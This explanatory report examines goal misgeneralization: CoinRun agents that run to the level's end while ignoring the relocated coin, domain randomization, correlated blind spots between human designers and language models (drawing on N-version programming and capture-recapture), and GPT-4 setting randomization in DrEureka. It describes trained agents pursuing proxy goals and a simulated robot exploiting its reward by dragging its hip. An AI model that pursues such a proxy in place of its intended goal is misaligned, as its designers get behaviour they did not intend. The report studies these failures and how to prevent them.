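# Do language models and human designers overlook the same confounds?

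## What a designer has to guess before training

Machine-learning systems learn a task from examples or from trial and error, and they sometimes learn a different task from the one their designers intended. A common cause is a feature that accompanies the right answer throughout training but not afterward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) collects cases from medicine. An algorithm that sorted pictures of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. A system that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays was more likely to report it in images from hospitals whose patients were in worse health. To prevent such failures, someone has to guess before training which irrelevant features a system might pick up, and then vary them. Designers have usually made that guess themselves, but some now ask a language model, which has learned from text written by people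 like them. If designers and language models overlook the same features, asking the model helps less than it seems to.

A *factor* is any feature of the training data or environment that someone could vary, such as lighting, friction or the length of an answer. A *confound* is a factor that correlates with the intended goal in training but not everywhere else, so a system can learn to follow it instead of the goal. A *shortcut* is a confound that a trained system relies on. The ruler was a confound as soon as someone had assembled the pictures, and it became a shortcut only when the algorithm relied on it.

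Usage in the field is looser than this. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, uses "confounder" only for a common cause of two correlated things and calls the misleading correlation spurious. The survey also distinguishes two sources of correlations, which a designer has to think about differently. Some correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing in front of water more often than land birds do. Others come from how someone gathered the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Knowing about birds helps a designer anticipate the correlation with water but not the one with the signature.

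### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to measure whether game-playing agents learn a skill or merely memorize the levels they practise on. The character starts at the far left, a single coin sits at the far right, and the obstacles in between kill on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates each level, varying its difficulty, the number and size of its sections and the frequency of obstacles. Procgen, a later suite of sixteen games described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), includes CoinRun and varies the artwork as well. Its designers expected that an agent would have to become robust "across all axes of variation" to master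 any of the games.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour has brought reward, to train agents on game levels where a coin was always at the right end. When they then moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and running to the right had earned exactly the same reward in training, and the agents had learned to run to the right, which seems to have been easier to learn.

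Once someone had thought of the coin's position, the problem was easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often, and larger shares helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* replicated the experiment with the coin spread over the last fifth of each level, and agents trained that way found coins anywhere.

Varying colours or backgrounds would not have separated the coin from the right end of the level. *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the visual features that vary in Procgen's CoinRun, including the background image, the character's colour and the theme of the walls. The coin sits at the right end under every combination of these, so an agent that runs right still collects every reward. The agents that ignored the coin had trained in an adapted version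 of this varied game, and Langosco and colleagues concluded that it had the wrong kind of diversity.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues make this reason precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They compare a true goal with a proxy goal, here reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every way of playing that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Suppose a fraction α of the training levels distinguishes the two goals, and scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues only the proxy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops near the optimum, say within ε of it, so if α ≤ ε, training may produce this agent. Changing the background leaves a non-distinguishing level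 non-distinguishing, so α stays at zero, whereas moving the coin raises it. The theorem shows only that an agent can still have the wrong goal after training. Which goal it learns depends on its architecture and training method.

Colour can be a confound in other cases, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. If the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, a few red lines in training would have helped more than any number of new positions.

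Fixing the coin's position was a reasonable choice for Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, who wanted to measure memorization and didn't need the coin to move. Their paper also includes a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins at random so that the agent has to explore. The designers therefore knew that a coin's position could vary, but knowing this is easier than foreseeing that an agent might take the position for the goal.

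### Domain randomization and its list

The usual defence is *domain randomization*, which means varying chosen factors at random during training so that the system cannot rely on them. A designer lists the factors that should not matter and gives each a range, and the simulator repeatedly draws new values from those ranges.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used the method to train a network in simulation to locate objects on a real table. Their list covered:

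- the number and shape of distracting objects
- the positions and textures of everything on the table
- the textures of table, floor, background and robot
- the position, angle and field of view of the camera
- the number, placement and shine of the lights
- random noise in the image

The trained detectors located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. Designers still list the factors to randomize. In *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark for instruction-following robots, each task's configuration lists these factors, such as the lamps' colour temperature or the material of a bowl.

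*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) treats an image o(x, e) as a function of relevant properties x, such as an object's position, and irrelevant properties e, such as its texture. Training minimizes the average error over random draws of both. If the correct answer y is independent of e, this pushes the network towards predictions that ignore e. The result applies only to properties the designer included in e. If she left out a property that never changes in training, the network may or may not depend on it. Tobin and colleagues knowingly kept the table's height fixed, because a single uncalibrated camera would otherwise have given the network too little information. In CoinRun, the omitted property was the coin's position.

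Variation might still protect against some things that nobody listed. Tobin and colleagues hypothesized that with enough variety in simulation, the network would treat the real world as one more variation. Their detectors worked on real photographs that showed tape and wires on the floor, which the simulated scenes lacked. But the simulations did vary the floor's texture, and the network may have treated a floor with wires as just another variation in texture. This kind of protection did not appear in CoinRun, despite the variety of its levels, and a designer can't count on it.

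Other methods try to do without the list. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible play. If a mouse in a maze ignores the cheese and runs to a corner, the adversary gains by moving the cheese away from the corner, even if nobody has named "corner" as a danger. They prove that an ideal version of this training prevents the failure on every level the adversary can choose. In their experiments, existing versions resisted it better than domain randomization did, though not in every case. The adversary can move the cheese only if someone has built an environment where the cheese can move and the reward stays correct when it does, so the training removes much of the need for the designer's foresight, but not all of it.

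### Naming, ranging, checking

Choosing the randomization includes two tasks, naming a factor and choosing the range over which to vary it, though people often speak of it as one. Checking whether the system relies on the factor anyway is a separate task that comes after training. A person or a program can be good at one of these tasks and useless at another.

To name a confound, a designer has to judge which features are relevant to the task, and the data alone cannot settle that. Tobin and colleagues randomized the textures of all objects because their detector needed only shape and size. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) leaves object textures unchanged because some of its tasks depend on an object's colour. Both decisions are sensible, and a table of correlations would not have produced either. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*,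 makes the general argument with restaurant reviews, where both "pizza" and "amazing" may go with positive reviews. Only someone who knows about food and English can tell that the link with "pizza" would break among reviewers who dislike pizza, while the link with "amazing" would hold nearly everywhere. He concludes that spurious correlation cannot be meaningfully defined without such domain knowledge.

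Choosing a range is closer to engineering. Tobin and colleagues varied the camera's position within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm around its estimated position. If the range is too narrow, the confound can remain usable. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese in a maze appear anywhere within a region around one corner, and the agent kept using location as its guide until the region was quite large. Computers can take over much of this work. In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) used an optimization procedure to adjust the distributions for two simulated walking robots, with a second simulator in place of the real world. Performance in that second simulator rose by 102% and 80% on average over the default settings. The procedure adjusted a fixed list of masses, damping coefficients and gravity, nine numbers for one robot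 and fifteen for the other, and could not add parameters to it. Language models now set such ranges too, but their success at this is little evidence that they can name a parameter missing from the list.

Checking for a shortcut is hard because a system can succeed by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so most of the apparent success probably came from running into the coin by chance. When the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* made the coin invisible, the agent's reward hardly changed. Even after a check of this kind, a designer may misidentify the shortcut. To test whether their agent was heading right or heading for the wall where the coin had always stood, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

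Each of these checks began with somebody suspecting the coin's position. Someone without that suspicion would have tested the agent on new levels with the coin in its usual place and found nothing wrong. An *auditor*, the person or model that checks the training or the trained system for faults, has to name factors just as a designer does.

### A language model as proposer

The *proposer* is the person or model that lists candidate confounds. A language model needs only a description of the task and a question to fill this role. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) gives a language model a description of a mouse that must learn to get the cheese in a maze, and asks in which settings the trained system would fail to generalize. The answer includes moving walls, new obstacles and, under the heading "Variations in Goal Location", the possibility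 that the mouse may learn to go to a fixed place.

That is the right confound, but Langosco and colleagues had already published it, in an example with a mouse, a maze and cheese. The model may have reasoned its way to the answer or recalled it, and we can't tell which from the exchange. It had seen no maze and no record of a training run when it answered, so its proposals came from its *text prior*. A language model's text prior is the set of tendencies it acquired from its training text, which determine what it proposes before it sees evidence about the case at hand.

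A language model's prior comes from text, and people write down the confounds they think of. If roboticists rarely consider a factor, they will rarely write about it, and a model trained on their writing may have little chance to learn it. But papers also report confounds that people found only after a failure, such as rulers, hospitals and coins, and a model may have been trained on dermatology papers that a robot designer will never read.

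A list's quality depends on its *coverage*, the share of the important confounds that it contains. Length is a poor guide to coverage. A CoinRun designer who listed backgrounds, character colours, wall themes, section lengths and obstacle frequencies would have had five sensible entries but missed the confound that the agents followed. A proposer and an auditor have a shared blind spot if they both fail to name a confound for the same reason, and the harm this does depends on how often their omissions coincide.

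Whether a language model overlooks the same confounds as people depends on whether it is compared with one designer, a team, or everything written on the subject. In the case of the pneumonia detector, an engineer working alone might never think of the hospital as a confound, but a team that included a radiologist might. The published literature has included it since 2018. A model that lists the hospital has done better than the engineer, and perhaps the team, without adding anything to the literature. Experiments that compare a model with individual designers can therefore show a real advantage without showing whether the model can find confounds that nobody has written about. A test of that would ideally use a confound that people discovered only after the model's training text ended.

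The written record may limit a model less than it seems to, since a model can combine things that people wrote about separately. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a hypothetical assistant that learned to arrange one woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. It learned "book a restaurant" where she wanted "book what she prefers", and there was no pandemic at any point in its training. By 2019 people had written plenty about epidemics and about calendars, but probably very little that listed an epidemic among the things to vary when training a scheduling assistant. A model that connected the two subjects in 2019 would have named a confound that no designer had written down.

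## Why two lists can miss the same confounds

A designer who adds a language model's list of confounds to her own gains only the confounds she had missed. Suppose she and the model each overlook 42% of the confounds that matter in a task. The two lists together will overlook about 18% (42% of 42%) only if the omissions are independent, meaning that knowing she missed a confound tells us nothing about whether the model missed it too. Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s, with programs instead of lists, and worked out why independence is so hard to get.

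### Some cases are harder than others

The engineers were studying N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions then run on every input, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, any two versions fail together on one input in a million.

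Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this calculation can go wrong even when the teams really do work separately. Imagine everyone who might have written the program, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose version would give a wrong answer on input x. A version picked at random fails on x with probability θ(x). Two versions picked separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², because neither programmer influenced the other. In use, though, the inputs vary. Averaged over them, one version fails with probability E[θ], and two versions fail together with probability

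E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the prediction from independence. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. A variance is never negative, so joint failures are on average at least as common as independence predicts. The two figures are equal only if every input that can come up is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than 0.25. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one land tails makes it more likely that the 0.6 condition holds. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*,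 explain failing programs the same way. If one version has failed, the input was probably difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

A small variance in difficulty can matter a lot when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies, so they assumed a distribution that seemed reasonable to them, in which the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input makes more than a tenth of the versions fail. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to push the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but under the assumed distribution it takes seventeen.

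### Ten confounds

The same equation applies to lists if confounds replace inputs and θ is the probability that a proposer misses a given confound. Suppose a task has ten equally important confounds. Six are salient, and a proposer names each with probability 0.9. The other four are obscure, and a proposer names each with probability 0.1. These probabilities are the same for the designer and the model, but neither sees the other's list.

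Each of them misses 6 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.2 confounds on average, or 42%. Independence predicts that both miss 10 × 0.42² ≈ 1.8. The true expectation is

6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9² = 0.06 + 3.24 = 3.3.

The model's list has 5.8 entries on average, but adding it to the designer's list only reduces the number of omitted confounds from 4.2 to 3.3. If she has missed a confound, the chance that the model has missed it too is therefore 3.3/4.2, or 79%. Nearly all the confounds missing from both lists are obscure, because the two lists together nearly always include all six salient ones. More proposers of the same kind would mostly repeat those six, so it would take eight of them to reduce the expected omissions to 1.7.

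Lists have one advantage over programs. A designer can vary every factor that appears on either list, so only one proposer needs to name a confound. Littlewood and colleagues describe the engineering equivalent, a reactor protection system with two channels, either of which can shut the plant down. A majority vote is a poor way to combine lists, because most proposers miss obscure confounds. Eckhardt and Lee found that if more than half of programmers go wrong on an input, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If three proposers with the shared profile keep only the entries that at least two of them named, an obscure confound has a 2.8% chance of being kept, compared with a 10% chance of appearing on a single proposer's list. Merging the lists is better, although it gives the designer more factors to randomize, some of them probably irrelevant.

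These numbers are invented, and real confounds don't matter equally. The true figure here is less than twice what independence predicts, but the gap can be much larger when misses are rare. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs and four possible programs in which a single program fails with probability 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability of about 0.00003, but the true figure is 0.0037, roughly 110 times higher.

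### Twenty-seven versions of one program

How much difficulty varies in practice is an empirical question. Knight and Leveson tested for independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from a single specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read a set of radar points, check fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, and the tests differed between programs so that they would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference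 program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, when about 126 such inputs would be expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. The difference is about 100 standard deviations. Eight programs failed on two of the inputs.

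All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or course probably doesn't explain them. The specification called for comparing angles, but four programmers compared their cosines, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a line. Knight and Leveson had taken care over the specification and did not think ambiguity in it caused any of the common faults. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

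They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, and that common faults may be the ones left over after compilers and tests catch the slips peculiar to one programmer. Something similar could happen when colleagues review a designer's list of confounds. The colleagues will quickly add whatever only the designer forgot, so the remaining omissions are the ones they all share.

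The experiment used one small application, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment showed that failures were not independent, but extra versions can still improve reliability. Littlewood and colleagues report that the three-version systems that could be built from the 27 programs were on average ten times as reliable as the single programs, though some were considerably worse than some single programs.

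In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which use a language model to write and revise software. The agents worked from the original specification, and 48 of their 69 programs passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 predicted. Each of the three programming languages had 419 joint failures on its own, so a single group of inputs probably accounts for most of the total. In the most common mistake, which agents from different companies made, a program calculated the circle that passes through three points when it needed the smallest circle that contains them. Voting helped here too, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for three. But it could improve even the worst of the more erratic programs only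 so far, because some trios still failed on 419 inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) also found more joint failures than expected across twelve language models.

All of this evidence is by analogy. Writing a program to a specification differs from listing what might go wrong in training, because the programmer is at least given the conditions to cover. Neither Knight and Leveson nor Ron and colleagues paired a person's program with a language model's, which would be a closer parallel to a designer and her model.

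### A second reader with other weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered versions that come from deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the probability of joint failure becomes

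E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Here it is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that instead of the model, the designer of the ten-confound example brings in an auditor who names each salient confound with probability 0.5 and each obscure one with probability 0.6. On its own the auditor's list is worse than the model's, as it misses 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4 = 4.6 confounds, or 46%. Together, the designer and the auditor miss

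6 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.3 + 1.44 ≈ 1.7,

which is about half of what she and the model leave, and a little below the 1.9 that independence would give. Anyone who chose between the auditor and the model by testing each alone would choose the wrong one.

A second reader helps most by naming confounds the designer is likely to miss. Each confound counts in the sum in proportion to the designer's chance of missing it, so an obscure one weighs nine times as much as a salient one. A reader who never names a salient confound but names each obscure one with probability 0.25 would list one confound on average. That list would help the designer exactly as much as the model's list of 5.8, because either would leave an average of 3.3 confounds undetected.

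However, a reader has to be reliable as well as different from the designer. A reader who names salient confounds with probability 0.1 and obscure ones with probability 0.2 has the opposite preferences from the designer, but still leaves 3.4, slightly more than the model does. Littlewood and colleagues give the same warning about methods of programming. Programs written with method B may tend to fail on quite different inputs from those written with method A, yet be so unreliable that two programs written with A do better than one of each.

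We can't assume a negative covariance either. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation for Knight and Leveson's programs and a negative one for an experiment with planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call contrived. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They concluded that someone has to measure the dependence between two versions, and the same applies to a designer and an auditor.

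### Why agreement misleads

A designer cannot calculate the 3.3 for a real task because she doesn't know how many confounds there are. She can see how much two lists agree, and it is natural to feel reassured if the model's list nearly matches hers.

Biologists have a method that turns this feeling into a number. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* describes how they catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second sample. If a third of the second sample has marks, then the first sample probably contained about a third of the population. With samples of n₁ and n₂ animals, m of them in both, the estimate of the total is n₁n₂/m. Software engineers use the method to estimate how many defects remain in a document after several people have inspected it. In *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El Emam and Laitenberger (1999) studied the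 case of two inspectors, which is the closest to a designer and a model. Engineers use the estimate to decide whether a document needs another inspection, and a designer wants to know the same about her list.

In the ten-confound example, the designer and the model each list 5.8 confounds on average, and 4.9 appear on both lists. The estimate is 5.8²/4.9, or about 6.9. Between them the lists contain 6.7 different confounds, so the designer would conclude that almost nothing is missing. The calculation for the auditor goes the same way:

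| Average number of confounds | Designer and model | Designer and auditor |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| On at least one list | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Estimated total | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| Estimated to be missing | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Actually missing | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The pair whose lists overlap more has covered fewer of the confounds, but the estimate ranks the two pairs the other way round. This again happens because confounds vary in difficulty. If p is the average chance of naming a confound, two proposers with a shared profile will both list a fraction p² + Var(θ) of all the confounds, but the method assumes p². The larger overlap makes the estimate too low. With the auditor, the covariance is slightly negative, so the estimate is slightly too high.

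Engineers know about this weakness. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) calls the statistical independence of inspectors a simplifying assumption of such models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) recommends a version that lets some defects be easier to detect than others, with the jackknife estimator, which uses the number of defects that only a few inspectors found. With two lists, the simplest jackknife adds half of the 1.8 confounds that appear on only one list to the total of 6.7 different confounds. This gives 7.6, which is better than 6.9 but still far from ten.

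A better formula would have limited benefit, because two lists contain little information about confounds that rarely appear on either. If the task had eight obscure confounds instead of four, the real total would rise from ten to fourteen. Each list would grow by only 0.4 entries on average, and the capture-recapture estimate would rise from 6.9 to 7.8, so a designer would have trouble telling the two situations apart.

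Agreement is more informative if the designer has a separate reason to think that the second reader's weaknesses differ from hers. Without that reason, a near-identical list from a language model could equally well mean that both lists are nearly complete or that the designer and the model came up with the same confounds and missed the same others.

### Does a language model share the designer's profile?

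So far, this report has assumed that the model and human designers tend to miss the same confounds. The reason to expect this is that the model learned from text people wrote. If few roboticists consider a factor, few write about it, so it should be rare in both designers' lists and the model's answers. Ron and colleagues raise a related worry about their coding agents. They suggest that a shared university curriculum could have led Knight and Leveson's programmers to err in the same cases, and that shared training text could have the same effect on the agents.

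The weak step in this argument is the assumption that what people write reflects what they think of. Experts rarely write down what every colleague knows, and a confound that caused a well-publicized failure may get more attention in the literature than from a designer planning a simulation.

Models and human designers could also miss the same confounds without the models inheriting anything from human text. A description of CoinRun mentions a coin at the far right, but not that the coin could be somewhere else. Anyone working from that description has to imagine the alternative, whatever they have read before. If confounds are hard to notice for this reason, just as some parts of Knight and Leveson's specification seem to have been hard for everybody, then training a model on different text would do little good, but giving it something other than the usual description might help.

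One objection to this argument is that a model has read across many fields, including radiology as well as robotics. Suppose this raises its chance of naming each obscure confound from 0.1 to 0.4 and leaves its chance of naming the salient ones unchanged. The expected number of confounds that both lists miss then falls from 3.3 to 2.2, a larger reduction than the model's entire list produced in the original example. But this objection holds only if a question about robots leads the model to recall what it learned from radiology, and it may well not.

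A designer can also show the model some data. The rulers in the pictures of skin lesions were visible however often anyone had written about rulers. This seems the most promising way to change the profile, since the model's proposals would then depend partly on the case at hand and less on its text prior. But as Eisenstein argued, one cannot tell from data which correlations are misleading. A feature that never varies in the training data has no correlation to find, so a proposer would have to notice that it never changes. In the nearest engineering equivalent, two safety systems work from different physical measurements. Littlewood and colleagues do not accept this difference as proof that the designers' mistakes will be independent, and ask for positive evidence.

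The third reply is that a model need not answer with the human profile. A designer can give the model her own list and ask for confounds that aren't on it, or ask for causes of failure that most engineers would overlook. Even if the profile stays the same, repeating the request gives an entry with a probability of 0.1 more chances to appear, as long as the answers vary. These methods improve coverage only if the new entries are confounds that the designer would have missed, and asking for unusual answers can just as easily produce factors that don't matter.

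To find out which of these is right, an experimenter needs a task whose important confounds are known from a source other than the two proposers, such as failures in use. She would ask many designers for their lists, ask the model many times, and count how often each side names each confound. She would learn little from overall coverage, since in the example the model covers 58% and the auditor 54%. She would learn more from the confounds that most designers miss. A model with the shared profile names two or more of the four obscure ones in about 5% of its lists, whereas a proposer like the auditor does so in 82%. Even a few lists would distinguish the two on one task, but a claim about models in general would require many tasks.

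The same experiment could show what causes a difference. If reading across fields is what helps the model, it should name obscure confounds that another discipline has written about and miss those that no one has written about. If data help, the model should name confounds more often when the experimenter adds training examples to the description. If the description itself makes confounds hard to spot, people from unrelated fields should miss the same ones as the designers and the model, and all of them should do better with a description that records where the coin stood in every training level.

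## Language models choosing what to randomize in robot simulation

In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) let the language model GPT-4 design the simulated training of real robots. GPT-4 wrote the reward function and decided how widely to randomize physical properties such as friction and mass. On average, the robots did somewhat better than robots trained with settings that researchers had designed by hand. However, the researchers gave GPT-4 the list of properties it could choose from, so the experiment mainly tested its choice of ranges.

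### How DrEureka works

The first step is to write the reward function, the code that scores the robot's behaviour during training. DrEureka takes its method for this from *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which tested it only in simulation. GPT-4 receives a task description and the code that defines what the robot can sense and do, then writes 16 candidate reward functions. A program trains a robot with each one and reports the results to GPT-4, which then writes 16 revisions of the best candidate. A run has five such rounds.

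Ma and colleagues, rather than GPT-4, came up with a safety instruction for real robots and added it to the task description. It called for steady movement and specified the height of the torso. Without the instruction, a four-legged robot reached 1.83 metres per second in simulation by dragging its hip and three of its feet along the ground, but the real robot fell on its face at the starting line. With the instruction, the simulated robot was a little slower, at 1.70 metres per second, but the real one could run.

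The second step finds a feasible range for each physical parameter. A program changes one parameter at a time and checks whether the robot trained in the first step still succeeds. The lowest and highest values at which it succeeds become the limits. For example, the program tried shifting the robot's centre of mass by between −10 and 10 units, and the limits were −0.1 and 0.1. Since the other parameters stay at their defaults, the program does not check whether the robot can cope with several extreme values at once.

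GPT-4 then receives the task, the list of parameters and their feasible ranges, with instructions to decide which parameters are worth randomizing, choose a range for each of those, and explain its choices. The prompt also includes a warning that more randomization makes the task harder to learn. In one answer for the four-legged robot, GPT-4 narrowed friction from 0–10 to 0.5–5, to cover surfaces such as tiles, grass and dirt. It kept bounciness low because the robot would be running rather than bouncing, and varied gravity slightly to imitate slopes.

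GPT-4 answered the prompt 16 times, and each answer became the setting for a new round of training. Each simulated robot trained under different conditions, so their scores were not comparable. Ma and colleagues therefore tried all 16 on the real robot to pick the best setting.

### What the robots did

The four-legged robot had to run along a five-metre track at a target speed of 2 metres per second. The table gives average results on the real robot. Every row below the first uses the reward function that GPT-4 wrote.

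| Training settings | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed reward and randomization | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 settings | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 settings | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| No randomization | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Human-designed randomization | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| The whole feasible range of every parameter | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| Random choices within the feasible ranges | 0.98 | 2.81 |
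| GPT-4's choices without the feasible ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |

The best of the 16 settings has an unfair advantage over the human design, because Ma and colleagues chose it using the same real-world trials that they report. The average is a better comparison. With the reward held fixed, GPT-4's randomization averaged 1.66 metres per second (standard deviation 0.25) and the human-designed randomization averaged 1.35 (standard deviation 0.16). The baseline had also trained for a range of speeds, not just 2 metres per second. Ma and colleagues attach little importance to the exact ranking and present the comparison as a test of whether the method is useful.

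GPT-4's choices do seem to have helped. Random choices within the same feasible ranges produced a much slower robot, slower even than one trained without randomization. But GPT-4's judgement was nearly useless without the measurements from the second step. When it saw only the parameters' names, 15 of the 16 resulting robots moved so violently that Ma and colleagues recorded a speed of zero, and many of them triggered the motors' safety cut-off. GPT-4 couldn't supply sensible values from what it had learned from text, though a newer model might.

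Ma and colleagues also take this failure as evidence that GPT-4 had not memorized the human-designed ranges, which were available in public code. They argue that if it had, it could have reproduced them without help. This argument applies only to the ranges' numerical values, because the prompt included the parameters' names in every version of the experiment.

The second task was to turn a cube in a robotic hand for 20 seconds. The hand turned it by 3.24 radians with the human-designed settings, by 4.67 on average with GPT-4's settings, and by 9.39 with the best of GPT-4's settings. The hand held the cube for the full 20 seconds with the human-designed settings, but for only 16.3 seconds on average with GPT-4's.

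### Who wrote the list

Ma and colleagues let GPT-4 choose which parameters to vary and how far to vary them, but it had to pick the parameters from a fixed list.

Ma and colleagues describe in the appendix how they compiled the menu. For the four-legged robot, they began with an existing simulation and added the joints' stiffness, damping, friction and armature (extra inertia). They found these in the simulator's documentation and left out a few properties that turned out to have no effect, which gave a list of 13 parameters. For the hand, the original designers had randomized five physical parameters, and Ma and colleagues added five more, including the cube's friction and bounciness.

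Some of DrEureka's advantage over the human designs could therefore come from the longer lists, which people also wrote. The experiment doesn't show whether it does, because GPT-4 never chose ranges for only the parameters that the original designers had used.

GPT-4 may have done little selecting from the list of parameters. The appendix gives one sample answer for each of three tasks, and in all three GPT-4 randomized every parameter on the list (13 for running, 10 for the cube and 16 for a task in which the four-legged robot balanced on a yoga ball). It set only the ranges, often describing a parameter as less important and giving it a small range.

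In the yoga-ball task, the simulator treated the ball as a rigid solid, while the real ball was hollow and changed shape under the robot's weight. Ma and colleagues noticed this confound themselves and explained it in the prompt. GPT-4 couldn't make the simulated ball soft, so it varied the ball's friction and bounciness widely and gave the real ball's behaviour as the reason.

The robot stayed on the real ball for 15.4 seconds on average in the laboratory, where a person held it on a leash, and for over four minutes in outdoor tests. Randomizing the listed factors may have protected the robot against a factor that wasn't on the list. It's hard to know how much GPT-4's ranges contributed, because this task had no human-designed settings for comparison and Ma and colleagues did not repeat it with other kinds of randomization.

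Tests on real robots can expose gaps in coverage that nobody anticipated, because a real floor differs from the simulated one in ways that nobody has listed, and a robot that relies on an unlisted factor may fail. Ma and colleagues also ran the four-legged robot on artificial grass, on a pavement and with socks on its feet, and it did at least as well as the human-designed baseline. The menu was evidently good enough for those conditions. But people chose what the menu covered, and GPT-4 could not have added anything important that they had left out.

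### Whether model-written rewards copy human ones

If a model trained on human text tends to repeat human designs, its reward functions should resemble those that people write. Ma and colleagues tested this for Eureka, whose rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. To find out whether Eureka's rewards were new or just reworded human ones, they recorded what each simulated robot did while training with a Eureka reward on nine of the tasks. They then scored every recorded step with both the Eureka reward and the human one, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores.

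Most of the correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative and the Eureka reward still worked much better than the human one. Ma and colleagues suggest that human rewards for difficult tasks are further from the best possible, which leaves more room for a different design. This is evidence that a language model can do more than reproduce what people have already designed.

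It is weaker evidence about confounds, because two rewards can use exactly the same variables and still correlate weakly. Suppose that speed and steadiness vary independently and have the same variance. One designer scores a robot by speed + 0.1 × steadiness, and another by 0.1 × speed + steadiness. The correlation between their scores is

(0.1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.2.

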